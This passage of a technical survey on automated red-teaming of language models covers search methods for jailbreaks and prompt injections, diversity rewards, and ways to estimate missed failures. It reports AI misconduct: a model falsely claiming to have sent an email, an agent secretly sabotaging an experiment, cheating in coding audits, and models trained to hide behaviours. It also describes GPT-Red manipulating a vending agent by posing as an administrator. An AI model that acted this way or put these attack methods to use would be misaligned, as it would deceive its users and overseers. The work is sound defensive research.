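In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how realistic the attack prompts were. They trained a small language model on real user prompts, then divided its perplexity on real prompts by its perplexity on the attacks. A higher ratio, which they call fidelity, means the attacks read more like real prompts. They also counted the different topics among up to 1,000 successful attacks in each of 14 harm categories.

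Jailbreak-Zero fine-tunes an attacker on pairs of better and worse attacks instead of evolving a front. The tester controls the trade-off by choosing the pairs. Some pairs contain a successful attack and an unsuccessful one, and others contain two successful attacks that differ in fidelity. Removing near-duplicates from the training data increases diversity. The table shows the results against Llama 3.1 8B, where an attack counted as successful only if all five sampled replies were unsafe.

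| Attacker | Success rate | Topics per category | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The last attacker beats the untrained one on every score, and none of the four trained attackers dominates another. This result shows only an improvement on the starting point. A better attacker could still exist, so the result doesn't justify the paper's description of its method as Pareto optimal.

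The comparison with other methods covers only success rates. On a standard set of 200 harmful requests, the version without fine-tuning succeeded on 99.5% against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5, both models from 2024. The best earlier results were 97.5% and 91.2%. The researchers counted a request as a success if any of 30 prompts worked.

### Which failures a front over-samples

A front always includes the best candidate on each score, even if that candidate is useless. In a search for successful and realistic attacks, an ordinary request that causes no failure is on the front if nothing else is as realistic. The uncorrupted inputs in the search by Arif and colleagues are on the front for the same reason, because they match the originals exactly but cause no loss of performance.

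NSGA-II spreads its population along the whole front, including the parts nobody would act on. Suppose a tester cares only about failures that score at least 0.3 on both success and realism. In the running example, this rules out the stretches of the front beyond B at one end and D at the other. Those stretches make up 53% of the front, measured the same way as crowding distance, so about half of an evenly spread population would lie there.

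A tester can avoid this by setting a minimum for each score. Deb and colleagues adapted how NSGA-II compares candidates to handle such requirements. A tester can also thin the front by hypervolume, dropping the failure that adds the least area. In the running example, this would drop E first and keep C, which adds the most area.

#### Near-misses behind the front

Pareto comparison takes no account of failure types. F is a weaker version of C, so losing it costs little. But if F were a leaked phone number and C were wrong allergy advice, NSGA-II would still put F in the second layer and drop it when space ran out. The front under-samples any type whose failures are always slightly milder or slightly less realistic than those of another type. (An archive that keeps the best attack in each category would save F.)

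Noise in the judge's ratings can also determine which failures survive. C beats F by only 0.02 on success and 0.07 on realism. If each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, C will beat F on both scores only about 38% of the time. F will beat C on both about 14% of the time, and the search would then rank the worse failure above the better one.

#### Too many scores

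With more scores, the front soon includes almost every candidate. The table shows how many of 100 random candidates would be on the front, on average, if the scores were independent.

| Number of scores | Candidates on the front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten scores, sorting candidates into layers removes almost none of them, so the choice of which to keep depends mostly on crowding distance. This tends to keep candidates with unusual combinations of scores, whether or not those scores are good. As scores are added, the front grows faster if they conflict and more slowly if they tend to rise together. A tester who wants success, realism, fluency, novelty and severity would therefore do better to combine some of them first, or to turn some into minimum requirements.

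### Do success and realism conflict at all?

If success and realism didn't conflict, one failure would be best on both. The front would contain only that failure, and every other rule would also rank it first, provided it passed any threshold. How much the choice of rule matters therefore depends on how strongly the scores conflict.

The way testers compare attacks can exaggerate the conflict between succeeding often and being hard to see. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, studied attacks that make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually compare these attacks under the same limit on how much each pixel can change, and stronger attacks then succeed more often but are more visible. When Dai and colleagues varied the limit and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger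 attacks were less visible on almost every measure, because a stronger attack can reach the same success rate with smaller changes to the image.

Similarly, part of the apparent conflict between objectives in a language-model search may come from a weak attacker. Before fine-tuning, steering Jailbreak-Zero's wording towards that of real users raised fidelity from 0.475 to 0.498 but cut the success rate from 21.1% to 12.6%. Fine-tuning raised both measures, although there was still a trade-off between them at the higher success rates.

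#### Giving the auditor real materials

Audits can apparently become more realistic without failures becoming rarer. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, using real system prompts, tools and code raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% without significantly changing how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The auditor chose these materials from an indexed library, and the researchers ran 50 audits per setup.

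If the cheating rate really stayed the same, the new audits dominate the old ones. The library helped by improving what the auditor could propose. Looking "too clean" had been a common giveaway, and the judge mentioned it much less often when the auditor used real materials. The judge mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor found the more complicated environments harder to keep track of.

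Codebases less closely related to the task reduced realism only slightly. With the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the target, cheating rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest change for Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test, and a win rate of 32.8% may be too low to reveal such a change.

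#### Giving the auditor better user prompts

The prompt-writing tool in *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* made single messages more realistic but did not improve whole audits. Researchers built the tool by showing a language model many real user prompts, then tried it in tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The realism win rate for the first user message rose from 23% to 47%, close to the 50% expected for real messages.

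With the tool, the judge cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of comparisons, down from 21%. The main remaining giveaways were the harmful scenario and how neatly the story developed. When the judge mistook a real conversation for a test, it also often cited harmful content, but rarely a neat story.

It is therefore better to fix the neat story than the harmful content, because the harmful content is part of what the audit tests. An auditor can learn to write messier stories without making the test easier to pass.

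## How does diversity enter the objective?

All five combination rules need a score for each attack, but diversity is a property of a set of attacks. A tester who wants variety has to either convert the set's diversity into a score for each attack or design the search so that variety arises in some other way.

### Giving one attack credit for a set's diversity

The simplest way to turn diversity into a reward is to give every attack in a group the group's overall diversity score. This fails under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attack's reward, so the shared score cancels out. CoFiBreak (Song et al.) therefore splits the score among the attacks. A judge labels the strategies in each attack, and an attack earns more for using strategies that are rare in its group.

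If a share q of the group's attacks use one strategy and nothing else, each of them earns −ln q. In a group of four where three attacks use fiction and one asks for a translation, each fiction attack earns 0.29 and the translation earns 1.39. The average of the four is 0.56, which is the group's entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the attacks spread over the strategies. (The full formula also adjusts for attacks that mix strategies.)

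Any way of converting diversity into a bonus for each attack loses something. If an attacker finds a valuable new attack and writes it eight times in one group, a bonus that compares attacks only with earlier groups rewards all eight copies in full, although seven add nothing. A bonus that compares attacks only within the group rewards none of them, although one deserves credit.

CoFiBreak also rewards differences in content, using two terms. One measures an attack's distance to the most similar attack in its group, and the other its distance to the most similar attacks from earlier training. In a small test with 30 goals, the average distance between attacks was 0.259 with both terms, 0.223 with the group term alone, 0.214 with the history term alone and 0.177 with neither.

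### Average distance and nearest neighbours

To compare attacks by meaning, researchers turn each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and measure the cosine distance between vectors. This distance depends on the angle between them, ranging from 0 when they point in the same direction to 2 when they point in opposite directions.

The curiosity-driven attacker's bonus for new meaning was based on each attack's average distance from all earlier attacks. Zhao and colleagues prove that this signal weakens as attacks accumulate. When an attacker with t earlier attacks almost repeats its latest one, the reward falls by less than 2/(t + 1), which is below 0.0002 after 10,000 attacks.

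Their alternative averages the distance to only the 16 most similar earlier attacks. The next table compares the two measures as the attacker repeats a hypothetical outlier, an attack at a distance of 0.9 from each of 10,000 earlier attacks.

| Copies already in the history | Average distance to all | Average distance to nearest 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.844 |
| 8 | 0.899 | 0.450 |
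| 16 | 0.899 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.818 | 0 |

A new attack on a common topic might be at an average distance of 0.6 from the 10,000 attacks and 0.2 from its nearest 16. If the reward uses the average distance to all attacks, repeating the outlier gets a higher reward than the new attack until the attacker has written about 3,300 copies. If the reward uses only the nearest 16, the new attack gets a higher reward after 13 copies.

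Zhao and colleagues' published samples suggest this happens in practice. Of six prompts that the curiosity-driven attacker wrote against two Llama chat models, four are about pigs. When the researchers plotted the meaning of each method's attacks over training, the curiosity-driven attacks moved mainly in one direction, while DiveR-CT's attacks spread out more evenly.

Average distance is also a poor measure of the diversity of a finished set. If attacks could differ in only one respect, on a scale from 0 to 1, a set with 50 copies of one attack at 0 and 50 copies of another at 1 would have an average distance of 0.51, while 100 attacks spaced evenly along the scale would have an average of only 0.34.

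Zhao and colleagues' tests fit this. The version of DiveR-CT trained on the average distance to all earlier attacks scored highest on average distance, at 0.41 against 0.39 for the version trained on the nearest 16, but lower on variety of wording. Using only the nearest neighbour gave slightly less variety of meaning than using 16. The gap in wording is larger than the variation between runs, but the other two gaps are about the same size as it.

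### Separating manner from topic

The distance between two texts mostly reflects their topics. Song and colleagues measured the similarity between pairs of attacks, where 1 means their vectors point in the same direction. With one text model and one list of strategies, attacks that shared both a goal and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered the average only to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. Rewarding raw distance therefore gives an attacker far more credit for changing the topic than for finding a new way to attack.

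CoFiBreak removes the goal from the numbers before measuring distance, as Beutel and colleagues' style factor did. In a two-number example, the first number stands for topic and the second for manner.

| Pair of attacks | Numbers | Similarity before removal | Similarity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic, different manner | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 | −1 |
| Different topic, same manner | (3, 1) and (−3, 1) | −0.8 | 1 |

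Real text models spread the topic over many numbers. The method finds and removes the directions that reveal the goal, so no linear formula can recover the goal from what remains.

Removing the goals from the attacks before measuring diversity can change how diverse an attacker appears. Song and colleagues tested ADV-LLM, an earlier attacker, on the 520 goals of AdvBench. The average distance between its attacks was 0.305, not far below CoFiBreak's 0.372. Without the goals, ADV-LLM's average fell to 0.004, while CoFiBreak's was 0.363, so nearly all of ADV-LLM's apparent variety had come from the list of goals.

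Each measure steers the search towards different failures:

| What the bonus rewards | What the search over-samples | What it under-samples |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Paraphrases of one idea | Separate failures whose triggers differ by a word |
| Average distance to all earlier attacks | Remote topics, even when repeated | New failures in common topics |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | Isolated attacks, including strange ones | Clusters of separate failures with similar triggers |
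| Distance after removing the goal | New ways of asking for the same thing | Failures that depend on the topic |

A question to the cooking assistant about peanuts and one about sesame may read almost alike but expose separate gaps in its allergy advice. All four measures would give the second question almost no credit because they compare attacks rather than the faults the attacks expose.

Distance also varies with attack length. Tava found that even before training, the shortest third of attack pairs had an average distance of 0.24–0.26, compared with 0.20–0.21 for the longest third. A distance bonus may therefore favour short attacks for reasons unrelated to what they test.

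### Keeping the best attack in each category

Quality-diversity search leaves diversity out of the score and uses it to decide which attacks compete. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, introduced this approach to red teaming. They set up a grid with ten categories of harm on one side and ten styles of attack on the other, and kept one attack in each of the 100 cells. The search repeats these steps:

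1. It picks an attack from the grid and a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current attacks work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's category and style.
3. A filter discards the new attack if its wording is too close to the original's.
4. A judge compares the target's reply to the new attack with its reply to the cell's current attack, and the attack that drew the more unsafe reply keeps the cell.

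The search therefore compares success only within a cell, so a mild failure in one category never competes with a severe failure in another. The tester doesn't have to decide how to weigh novelty against success.

The grid imposes its own reference population because it gives every cell an equal share. If the cooking assistant's three failure types each had one cell, each would make up a third of the results. Relative to failures in deployment, the sampling ratio would be 0.83 for rude jokes, 0.67 for wrong allergy advice and 3.3 for leaked phone numbers.

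#### Results from 2024

After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the attacks in the grid successful against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, and 98% against two less robust models. The search did worse when it rewrote attacks only within their own cells instead of moving them between cells, and also when it started from scratch each time.

These rates cover broad categories of harm. When Samvelyan and colleagues aimed the method at 100 specific harmful behaviours, it elicited 41 of them according to one classifier and seven according to another.

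The labels on the grid also don't guarantee variety. Without the filter on wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but near-identical attacks filled many of the cells. Overlap in wording across the grid rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Samvelyan and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to refuse attacks from 12 completed grids. The success rate of attacks from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the fine-tuned model, 39% of the new attacks worked. The attacks in the original grids were evidently more similar to one another than to the attacks that still worked.

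#### Later versions

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every attack that scores above 0.6 for success instead of only the best in each cell. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, this produced 10,418 different attacks instead of 100. The best attack in each cell succeeded up to 95.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming on the same data. Dang and colleagues measured variety of wording on one attack per cell and found it about the same for both methods.

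If the search keeps every attack that scores above a threshold, cells no longer hold equal shares of the attacks. Cells where the target fails easily fill up faster, so a tester's count of attacks will over-represent the easy categories.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* trains several specialised attackers and rewards each attack for matching the category and style the search requested. The paper argues that increasing the distance between texts doesn't necessarily vary their category or style. It reports covering 27.6% more of the grid of categories and styles than earlier training methods, but the comparison favours the new method because it was trained on the categories the test counted.

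#### Failures without a cell

Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that a tester fixes the grid's categories in advance. A failure that fits none of them has no cell of its own. The search may still find it while filling another cell, but will keep it only if the judge ranks it above the attack already there, and will then store it under the wrong label.

The 14 harm categories in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* include violent crime, privacy, elections and bad professional advice. None covers a model that tells its user it has sent an email when it has only written a file, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' audits. A search could report complete coverage without finding this failure. CoFiBreak's training has the same weakness, because its list of strategies is also fixed.

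### Sampling instead of maximising

All the searches so far look for the highest-ranked attacks. Another approach draws attacks at random, with better ones more likely. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, trains the attacker so that its probability of writing an attack is proportional to the attack's reward. One common way to do this is to minimise, for each attack x,

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

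where p(x) is the attacker's probability of writing x, R(x) is the reward and Z is a learned number that stands for the total reward of all possible attacks. The expression is zero when p(x) = R(x)/Z, so an attack with twice the reward becomes twice as likely.

The table shows how often such an attacker would produce each failure in the running example if these six were the only possible attacks. The last two columns use the reward raised to the tenth power, which brings sampling closer to maximising it.

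| Failure | Sum | Product | Sum, tenth power | Product, tenth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.5% | 8.8% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| B | 16.2% | 18.8% | 11.6% | 5.9% |
| C | 16.9% | 24.2% | 17.2% | 74.4% |
| D | 16.5% | 19.3% | 14.1% | 7.9% |
| E | 17.5% | 8.8% | 25.1% | 0.0% |
| F | 15.4% | 20.1% | 6.9% | 11.8% |

Sampling in proportion to the sum finds B, C and D, which maximising a weighted sum never does. But sampling this way hardly distinguishes between the failures, and even F gets 15.4% of the samples. Sampling in proportion to the product still favours C, although less strongly than maximising the product would.

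Under the sum, harmless prompts can make up most of the samples. An everyday request that causes no failure and scores 0.98 for realism has a sum of 0.98, almost as much as C. If there were 1,000 such requests, the six failures would make up only 0.6% of the samples. The product gives the harmless requests zero, so the attacker would never write them, but this depends on the judge giving them a success score of exactly 0. If it gave each one 0.01 instead, the failures would make up only about 10% of samples under the product.

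The number of attacks matters in the same way for failure types. A type with 100 variants gets 100 times the share of samples that a type with one variant gets, if every variant has the same reward. A tester may want this in a driving simulation. If the reward is a simulated run's probability when the run ends in a collision, and zero otherwise, sampling reproduces the simulation's own mix of collisions, with a sampling ratio of 1 for every type. In the earlier example with one late braking and 100 less likely swerves, 86% of the samples would be swerves.

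#### A replication in 2026

In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) repeated a method that S. Lee and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on example attacks, trained it as a flow network against Gemma3-4B, and then trained it further on its own most successful attacks.

| Stage | Success rate | Average similarity between attacks |
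|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on examples | 8% | 0.62 |
| After both later steps | 79% | 0.54 |

The attacks succeeded almost ten times as often and became less alike, whereas training for success alone usually makes them more alike. Ozcam and colleagues still consider the remaining similarity a weakness. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of the two later steps or compare them with ordinary reinforcement learning.

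The choice of judge also changed the balance between attack success and diversity. Switching the training judge from Qwen3Guard to Llama Guard made English attacks less successful but more varied, and had the opposite effect on Turkish attacks.

Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on the examples it starts with. Matching probabilities to rewards does little to make the attacker explore kinds of attack it has never produced, so someone has to supply the first examples. S. Lee and colleagues started from 3,003 prompts, and Ozcam and colleagues from 3,100, including 600 that they wrote to add manipulation techniques missing from the original set. Sampling may therefore keep known failure types in proportion to their rewards without finding new ones.

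### GPT-Red and training against many targets

In July 2026, OpenAI described an attacker that gets much of its variety from the targets it faces. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material such as web pages or emails to make an AI agent act against its user's wishes. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent production models.

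Each round of training works as follows:

1. The system picks a task, a target, a goal for the attacker and a place where the attacker may insert text, such as one search result.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the target and revises them, then submits one.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
4. The target continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
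5. Training updates both models.

Every attack must pass the validity check, which rejects attacks that change things a real adversary couldn't control and, in some tasks, those that break a format or length limit. The check is pass/fail, so a valid injection scores no higher for looking more natural.

GPT-Red was also trained to draw harmful answers from chatbots, with stricter rules for which attacks count. The reward measures how close the chatbot's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The system rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. It also rejects attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask for something like a translation, because otherwise an attacker could score well by supplying that content itself.

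#### Why one target led to mode collapse

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that training against many targets, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each target's particular weakness.

Suppose each of three targets resists a different one of three attack types. An attacker that always uses the same type beats two of the targets. One that identifies its target and switches type accordingly can beat all three, so the success reward itself favors variety. But it rewards only as much variety as the targets require. Two types are enough here, so the attacker has no incentive to learn the third. A weakness that all the targets share could also stay hidden if another attack already works on every one of them.

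To test for specialisation, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of their attacker against nine fixed targets, then tried the attacks it found for each target on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its targets. This test doesn't measure how varied the attacks on a single target were. The researchers judged that by reading the attacks, and they describe strong diversity even within the same task.

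#### What GPT-Red found

GPT-Red's early attacks were crude demands to ignore previous instructions. Later ones included text that imitated the target's own reasoning, so the target treated the attacker's plan as its own. In scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red-teamers or GPT-5.5. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. By posing as a trusted administrator, it got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

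In a separate test of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones, where GPT-Red continued to make progress. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

OpenAI used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. To test whether the model had learned to resist more than those attacks, the researchers trained it on the weaker half of one set and tested it on the stronger half. They also left whole types of task out of training and tested it on those. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and up to 89% in one. When GPT-Red made new attacks on it in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts worked.

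### How fast variety disappears

Tava's November 2026 experiment used one target and no reward for diversity. The table tracks diversity in its three runs. Diversity is the average distance between attacks on the same goal, so changes of topic can't inflate it, and it is given relative to the untrained attacker. The figures in brackets are first-attempt success rates, which started at 4% or less.

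| Training round | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 (42%) | 0.84 (4%) | 0.79 (35%) |
| 8 | 0.67 (92%) | 0.77 (38%) | 0.79 (58%) |
| 12 | 0.63 (85%) | 0.61 (58%) | 0.63 (77%) |

In two runs, diversity rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before it fell. In the first run, it stayed above the starting level for eight of the 24 attacker updates. A tester who checked that run at round 4 would have seen success increase tenfold with no loss of diversity.

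A filter for duplicates would have missed most of the decline in diversity. Near-copies rose from 0–5% of attacks on the same goal to only 13–21% by the end, while the rest became more alike without becoming identical.

The distance measure also missed a large difference between the first and third runs. By that measure, they had lost almost the same amount of diversity, but most of the final successes in the first run used fiction or a hypothetical, while those in the third mostly used one of four strategies. Tava labelled the strategies automatically by matching each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions, so an eighth strategy could easily have been given one of the seven labels.

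## How can a tester tell which failures were missed?

A tester can fail to notice that the search missed a strategy nobody has a label for, or that it dropped a failure type because the combination rule ranked it too low. The tester sees only what the search kept, and needs extra checks to find out what is missing.

### Why the results are not frequencies

Suppose half of a cooking assistant's failures in deployment happen when users type a question, and the other half when they paste in a badly scanned recipe. A realism judge scores the typed questions 0.7 but the pasted recipes only 0.5, because scanning errors look odd. A search generates 500 attacks of each type, with success scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and keeps the best 200.

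| Rule | Typed questions kept | Pasted recipes kept | Sampling ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 150 | 50 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
| Product, equal exponents | 167 | 33 | 1.67 and 0.33 |
| Realism of at least 0.4, then highest success | 100 | 100 | 1 and 1 |
| Realism of at least 0.6, then highest success | 200 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Success of at least 0.5, then highest realism | 200 | 0 | 2 and 0 |
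| Success of at least 0.8, then highest realism | 100 | 100 | 1 and 1 |

The ratios compare each type's share with its share in deployment, which is 50%. Under the sum, a pasted recipe needs 0.2 more success than a typed question to reach the same total, so the cutoff is 0.9 for pasted recipes and 0.7 for typed questions. Under the product, it needs 1.4 times as much success, so the cutoffs are 0.93 and 0.67. The thresholds either treat the two types equally or remove one completely, depending on their level. If the search kept only the best 100, the sum and the product would also exclude every pasted recipe.

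A tester who read the product's results as frequencies would conclude that typed questions cause five times as many failures as pasted recipes.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how unreliable this kind of inference can be. OpenAI tests its models on real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, results on these prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 54% of the time, little better than chance.

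Testers can use a uniform sample of real conversations as a reference population. Researchers took such a sample from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. For the same content, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, but it predicted rates less reliably. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Testers without access to private logs can use public conversations, which gave weaker but still informative predictions.

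A tester who knows the sampling ratios can divide the counts by them, which turns the sum's 150 and 50 back into 100 and 100. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar correction for tests whose inputs differ from those in deployment. That correction works only if the tester knows how much more common each input is in deployment than in the tests, and if that ratio has an upper limit. Drawing a tenth of the tests from deployment would keep the ratio from exceeding ten. An adversarial search normally meets neither condition, and no correction can restore a failure type that the search dropped entirely.

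Failure rates need similar caution when they are measured on a scenario produced by a search. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for serious misconduct by AI agents in simulated workplaces, then ran the scenarios on many models. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other 11 models never did. But the researchers had developed the scenario against only some of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate in another model may mean only that they hadn't found the version that would trigger the behaviour in that model. With only 20 runs, a model that never sabotaged the experiment could also still have a true rate of about 16%.

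### How many types are left to find?

A simple check is to plot the number of distinct failure types against the number of successful attacks. If the curve is still climbing when the search stops, there are more failure types to find.

Comparing two searches this way requires equal numbers of successes, because a search with more successes has had more chances to find each type. Ecologists solve the same problem with rarefaction, which calculates how many types a random sample of a given size would contain. If k of N successes belong to a type, the chance that a sample of n includes it is

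1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding these chances over all types gives the expected number. A search that found 160 rude jokes, 30 pieces of wrong allergy advice and 10 leaked phone numbers would show 2.6 types in a random 20 of its successes. A search that found all three types in only 20 successes has therefore done slightly better, although both totals are three. CoFiBreak's strategy counts use equal numbers of successes for the same reason.

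*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought more of these methods into software testing by treating whatever a test discovers as a species. One of them, the Good-Turing estimate, gives the chance that the next discovery will be of a new type. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calculates it by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of discoveries. If 12 types appear once among 200 discoveries, the chance is about 6%. A related method estimates how many types remain unseen by squaring the number of types seen once and dividing by twice the number seen exactly twice. If six types were seen twice in this example, the estimate is about 12 missing types.

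Both estimates describe what the same search would find if it continued. In the running example, a weighted sum returns only the near-gibberish breach (A) and the everyday request with a slight fault (E), whatever the weights. After many runs, neither type has appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, even though the search has missed B, C and D. *STADS* also notes that searches guided by feedback can produce sudden surges of discoveries, so a flat curve can be temporary.

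The tester has to sample from deployment to learn about failures there. Li, Hays and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain an unseen type of failure. Their method works like a series of bets. To rule out a chance of 10% or more, a gambler could start with 1 unit and multiply it by 1.05 after each session with no new type of failure and by 0.55 after each session with one. If the chance were 10% or more, these bets would not make money on average, and the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. Reaching 20, which takes 62 sessions if no new type appears, is good evidence that the chance is below 10%. The full method mixes many bet sizes and starting times, and the tester can check the bound after every session without invalidating it.

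In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures had been grouped into 538 types, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. Using a cheap judge and checking only some of its labels reduced the number of accurate labels needed to 896, but increased the number of sessions to 8,943.

The bound counts all failures equally, so a very rare failure with terrible consequences can remain undetected. That is one reason to run an adversarial search as well.

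### Scoring the successes again

Some of the types a search seems to have found may be judge errors. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for their effect:

measured success rate = h × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here h is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly labels as successes. If h is 90%, f is 5% and the true success rate is 2%, the measured rate is 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the apparent successes are false.

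Rescoring the attacks with a judge that the search never used, as Zhao and colleagues did for DiveR-CT, removes many of these errors. It won't remove errors that both judges make, so people should read a sample too.

The formula also shows why comparing two combination rules with the same judge may be unfair. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half of all attacks, and a judge is right 80% of the time about both. But the judge's measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%, because it makes a different mix of errors on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that attacks containing nonsense text produce odd replies, which judges more often mistake for successes. If so, a rule that tolerates gibberish will look more successful than it is. Testers should therefore compare the judge with human labels separately for each rule's attacks.

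### Trying a second rule and looking below the threshold

Running the search again under another combination rule can reveal failure types that the first rule ranked too low. In the running example, the weighted sum misses the plausible request (C), but a product with equal exponents finds it, and a sweep of realism thresholds adds B and D.

Any second run would find some new failure types, even under the same rule, so the tester should also repeat the first rule with a different random start. Only the additional new types found under the second rule, compared with this repeat, are evidence about the rule.

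The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first finds 20 types of failure and the second finds 15, with 10 in common. The second search found half of the types the first did, so if the searches were independent, the second probably found about half of all types. That makes about 30 in total, five more than the two searches found together. Searches that share an attacker and a judge also miss some of the same failures, so the true number is probably higher.

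With a threshold rule, the tester can look for missed failures with less work by checking the rejected candidates. The tester can take a random sample from just below the threshold, score it again with new replies and sort it by type. If a type is common in that sample but absent above the threshold, the threshold probably excluded it. In the earlier example, a realism threshold of 0.6 would leave all 500 pasted recipes just below it, at 0.5.

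A tester can look for missed failures in a sample of rejected attacks only if the system saves them. A trained attacker also stops proposing attacks that receive no reward, so the sample should include rejected attacks from early in training.

### Tests with known answers

None of these checks can establish exactly what a search missed. For that, the tester needs a target whose faults are already known.

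For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such targets by training each language model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they learned it and how the researchers trained them not to confess. An investigating agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

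With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, which used a helper model to write many varied prompts at once, raised the rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped on some models but never beat the best helper-model tool. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

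Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent didn't use. Some agents could make the model continue raw text, outside the chat format, but didn't try this in two-thirds of runs. A tester can therefore miss a failure because of the agent as well as the search.

Two auditing methods can have similar average success rates but miss different failures. Agents that could read summaries of Petri audits succeeded in 30.9% of runs, not far below the rate for ordinary chat. They identified deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat. But when the model withheld information to protect animals, they identified the behavior in 37 runs, compared with 60 for ordinary chat.

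Adding two ratings together may have contributed to these misses. Petri produced about 318 transcripts per model, and the researchers kept the 50 with the highest sum of ratings for how concerning and how bizarre the behaviour was. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited success to its narrow set of scenarios, but selecting by the sum may also have discarded useful transcripts.

A tester could measure that without running new audits, because a classifier given a description of the hidden behaviour can mark the transcripts that show it. Suppose 30 of the 318 transcripts show it. A random choice of 50 would include 4.7 of them on average, so if the sum kept only two, its sampling ratio would be 2/4.7, or 0.42. The tester could then select from the same transcripts with a product, a threshold and a Pareto front to see which behaviours each rule tends to drop. Measuring a rule's effect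 on training would take more work, since the tester would have to train a separate attacker under each rule.

Good results on AuditBench wouldn't guarantee good results elsewhere. Behaviours that researchers add by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, and all 14 behaviours in AuditBench are ones that somebody thought of.

### What the propensity bound can correct

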